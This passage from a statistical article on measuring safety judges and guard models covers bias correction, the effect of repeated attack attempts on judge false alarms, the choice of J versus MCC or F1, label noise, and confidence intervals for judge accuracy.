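For judge A, with its 1,000 labelled examples and 1,000 new responses from the 10% model, this gives a 95% interval of 10% plus or minus 5.5 points. If people labelled 1,000 of the model's responses directly, the interval would be plus or minus 1.9 points. The judge saves work only if the same labelled examples are reused for many models. Lee and colleagues tested current judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected rate to be more precise than a rate estimated directly from the same number of human labels.

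Reusing the examples assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example where this assumption fails. Half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures success rates of 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. J is 0.60 on both, so comparing J alone would not reveal the difference in error rates.

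Real judges' error rates vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe response that two kinds of judge often mistook for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

A correction can even make an estimate worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge whether two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, according to each method.

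| Method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction magnified an error by dividing it by a small J. Fiedler recommends first checking whether J differs between the models, but warns that passing this check is not enough. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the models were almost equal.

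Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, starts from the rate that people found in a small sample of the model's own responses. It then adjusts that rate according to how the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled responses differ from its verdicts on the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, but it needs new human labels for each model. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate is biased if misbehaviour is more or less common in the labelled sample than in the responses being measured, a difference that does not bias the Rogan–Gladen correction.

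### Attacks that make many attempts

Some attacks generate many responses to one request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. Each response gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied five attacks on four models and found that the Best-of-N attack, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, gained disproportionately from such errors.

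The formula for $y$ shows how quickly the problem grows, if we assume that the judge errs independently on each response. With ten attempts per request, a model that never misbehaves would have a measured success rate of 79% with judge A and 54% with judge B. Now compare requests where one of $N$ responses is harmful with requests where none is. The difference in the judge's chance of reporting success is

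$$J\,(1-\text{FPR})^{N-1}$$

For ten attempts, this is 0.15 for judge A and 0.24 for judge B. Judge B is better for this kind of attack, despite its lower J on single responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that four judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of responses. People had labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This left out most of the easy refusals, so the result does not estimate the judges' accuracy on ordinary output.

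### Which score picks the best judge?

Collot and colleagues tested their argument with 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had three judges, with TPR and FPR drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ranked the most pairs of models correctly. They calculated each score on a separate labelled set and checked whether using it to choose a judge would have led to the best one.

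| Score used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy, and therefore J, also had the smallest loss when violations were rare in the labelled set. Larger labelled sets helped every score, but the gains mostly levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 examples.

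The result is good evidence against F1, though the margin may be exaggerated. When TPR and FPR are independent random numbers, half of the judges flag harmless responses more often than harmful ones and tend to rank models backwards. F1 can still give a high score to such a judge if the judge flags nearly everything. Developers would rarely shortlist a judge like this, so the margin might be smaller on a realistic shortlist.

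The simulation also left out MCC and kappa, so it cannot show that J is better than either.

### Why sample size favours MCC

Any judge with a positive J and stable error rates would rank the models correctly given unlimited responses. With a finite sample, noise in the measured rates can change the order, so the risk of a ranking mistake depends on that noise as well as on the size of the gap between the rates.

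Suppose the judge reads $n$ responses from each of two models with similar rates. The measured gap is $J\,\Delta x$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{2y(1-y)/n}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\Delta x\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} \times \frac{J}{\sqrt{y(1-y)}}$$

Only the last factor depends on the judge. MCC is $J\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}/\sqrt{b(1-b)}$, and if the labelled set has the same prevalence as the models' responses, then $\pi = x$ and $b = y$. The factor is then MCC divided by $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, and this divisor is the same for every judge. So the judge with the highest MCC is most likely to detect the difference.

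The next table applies this to the models with true rates of 5% and 10%. Its figures are calculated from the two judges' published counts, and Collot and colleagues do not report them. The last row shows how many responses per model would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap, in points | 3.07 | 2.46 | 5.00 |
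| Standard error with 1,000 responses per model | 1.76 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.75 | 1.74 | 4.26 |
| Responses needed per model | 2,570 | 2,590 | 430 |

The two judges perform about equally well on this task, as their MCCs of 0.427 and 0.423 suggest. Judge A preserves more of the gap, but its extra false alarms add enough noise to cancel that advantage. Judge A also has a much higher J, which is misleading here.

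An analysis by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In it, a judged response provides $J^2/[y(1-y)]$ units of statistical information about the true rate, and a correct human label provides $1/[x(1-x)]$. The ratio of the first to the second is exactly MCC squared, which is 0.18 for both judges at the labelled set's prevalence. Even if the judge's error rates were known perfectly, it would take five or six verdicts to provide as much information as one human label.

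Which judge requires fewer responses depends on the violation rate. Distinguishing a model with a 1% violation rate from one with a 2% rate would take about 54,000 responses per model with judge A and about 49,000 with judge B. Distinguishing 30% from 40% would take about 960 with A and 1,210 with B. An MCC from a labelled set with a very different prevalence can therefore favour the wrong judge. It is safer to take TPR and FPR from the labelled set and calculate $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ for the violation rates one expects.

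J is a better basis for choosing a judge if the main worry is that error rates change from model to model. Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time, but the judge's false positive rate is 2 points higher on one of them. Applying the same correction to both models then creates a false gap of 2.9 points with judge A and 3.7 points with judge B, and collecting more responses does not remove it. But A's false positive rate is almost twice B's, and it may also vary more between models.

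### When the labels are wrong

So far the human labels have counted as the truth. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives an idea of how often they are not. Its developers reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on test sets. They attributed 66.6% to the guard, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy disagreement, where the test set and the guard's own rules draw the line in different places. (Some errors had two causes.)

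These shares probably make the guard look better than it is, because its developers used their own policy to decide whether the guard or the label was right. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they could not find cases where both were wrong. Even so, 19.4% is about 600 responses, or roughly 5% of the 12,347 in the six test sets, if all the errors came from those sets.

A set of labels is itself an imperfect judge. If its errors are independent of the guard's, they shrink the guard's surplus over guessing by the labels' own J, just as a judge shrinks the difference between two models. Dividing by the denominators of J and MCC then gives

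$$J_{\text{measured}} = J \times \text{Markedness of the labels}$$

$$\text{MCC}_{\text{measured}} = \text{MCC} \times \text{MCC of the labels}$$

The table shows the effect on the example guard, which has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, when 5% of the labels in each class are wrong.

| Score | 10% harmful, correct labels | 10% harmful, 5% wrong | 50% harmful, correct labels | 50% harmful, 5% wrong |
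|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.750 | 0.505 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| MCC | 0.680 | 0.529 | 0.759 | 0.683 |
| Kappa | 0.675 | 0.528 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| F1 | 0.711 | 0.591 | 0.865 | 0.824 |

Wrong labels do the most damage when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and 95 of those are labeled harmful along with 45 harmless ones. Almost a third of the messages labeled harmful are actually harmless, and the guard loses recall for correctly letting them through. J falls by a third, more than any other score, and it now varies with prevalence. Not varying with prevalence is J's main advantage over MCC, so that advantage depends on good labels.

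Shared mistakes can instead raise a guard's score. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on WildGuardTest and rechecked by hand the items where it disagreed with the human vote. This probably fixed mistakes, but GPT-4 was also one of the classifiers they ranked on the set, so it could influence the labels used to score it.

### How well people agree

The annotators of WildGuardTest agreed better on whether a response was a refusal (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72) than on whether a prompt (0.55) or a response (0.50) was harmful. Given the share of harmful items in the set, the kappas for harm imply that two annotators gave the same answer on roughly 78% of prompts and 86% of responses. This is the kappa paradox again, since raw agreement is higher but kappa is lower for responses, which are mostly harmless.

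Annotator disagreement limits how well even a perfect guard could score. If annotators err independently and equally often, the correlation between two of them is the square of each one's correlation with the truth. With a kappa of 0.55, a perfect guard would then have an MCC of about 0.74 against one annotator's prompt labels and about 0.91 against the majority label of three annotators. Real annotators probably make many of the same mistakes on borderline items, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

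Other papers report higher agreement, but often as raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, the researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments and had 95% raw agreement with the hired labellers on whether a response was harmful. In an audit of 500 WildGuard training items, GPT-4's raw agreement with the human majority was 92% on prompt labels, 82% on response labels and 95% on refusal labels.

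Some disagreements are about policy, and more careful labelling won't settle them. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for judges of AI agents (models that take actions with software tools), with separate strict and lenient labels for ambiguous cases. The same verdict can therefore be right under one standard and wrong under the other.

When neither the human labels nor the judge's verdicts can be treated as the truth, MCC and kappa have an advantage over J because they stay the same if labels and predictions are swapped, while J becomes Markedness. If the safety judges' verdicts were the truth and the human labels were the predictions, J would be 0.30 for judge A and 0.36 for judge B, even though judge A has the higher J when the human labels are the truth. MCC and kappa are therefore better for measuring whether a judge agrees with one person as well as another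 person would.

J is still suitable for ranking judges on a single set of labels. Independent label errors multiply every judge's J by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, as it does with MCC. The ranking can change with kappa or F1, because their denominators combine the labels' prevalence and each judge's flag rate differently from MCC's.

### Confidence intervals with few harmful items

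Collot and colleagues' labelled set had 1,000 responses but only 83 violations. J is the difference between two independent proportions, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

For MCC, *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) uses the delta method, which estimates how much small random changes in the four counts would change the score. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts using these methods.

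| | J | 95% interval | MCC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.614 | 0.52 to 0.71 | 0.427 | 0.35 to 0.50 |
| Judge B | 0.491 | 0.38 to 0.60 | 0.423 | 0.33 to 0.51 |

Even A's lead on J is uncertain. If the judges had been tested on separate samples, the interval for the difference would run from −0.02 to 0.27. Both judges read the same responses, so the correct interval could be narrower, but calculating it requires their verdicts on each response. A tester who has those verdicts can use the bootstrap, as Fiedler does, redrawing the responses at random many times and recalculating both scores on each draw.

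The 83 violations account for about 94% of the variance in judge A's J, so adding harmless responses would hardly reduce it. To estimate J to within ±0.05, a tester would need about 300 violations, or roughly 3,600 responses at the same prevalence. A set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses would need only about 940, but the tester would still have to find the harmful ones, and the MCC from such a set would not apply to models that rarely produce harmful responses.

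These formulas fail when a judge makes no mistakes on a small class. If it catches all 20 violations in a set, they estimate zero uncertainty in its recall. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to the count before calculating the interval. Recall then becomes 21 out of 22, with an interval from about 0.87 to 1.
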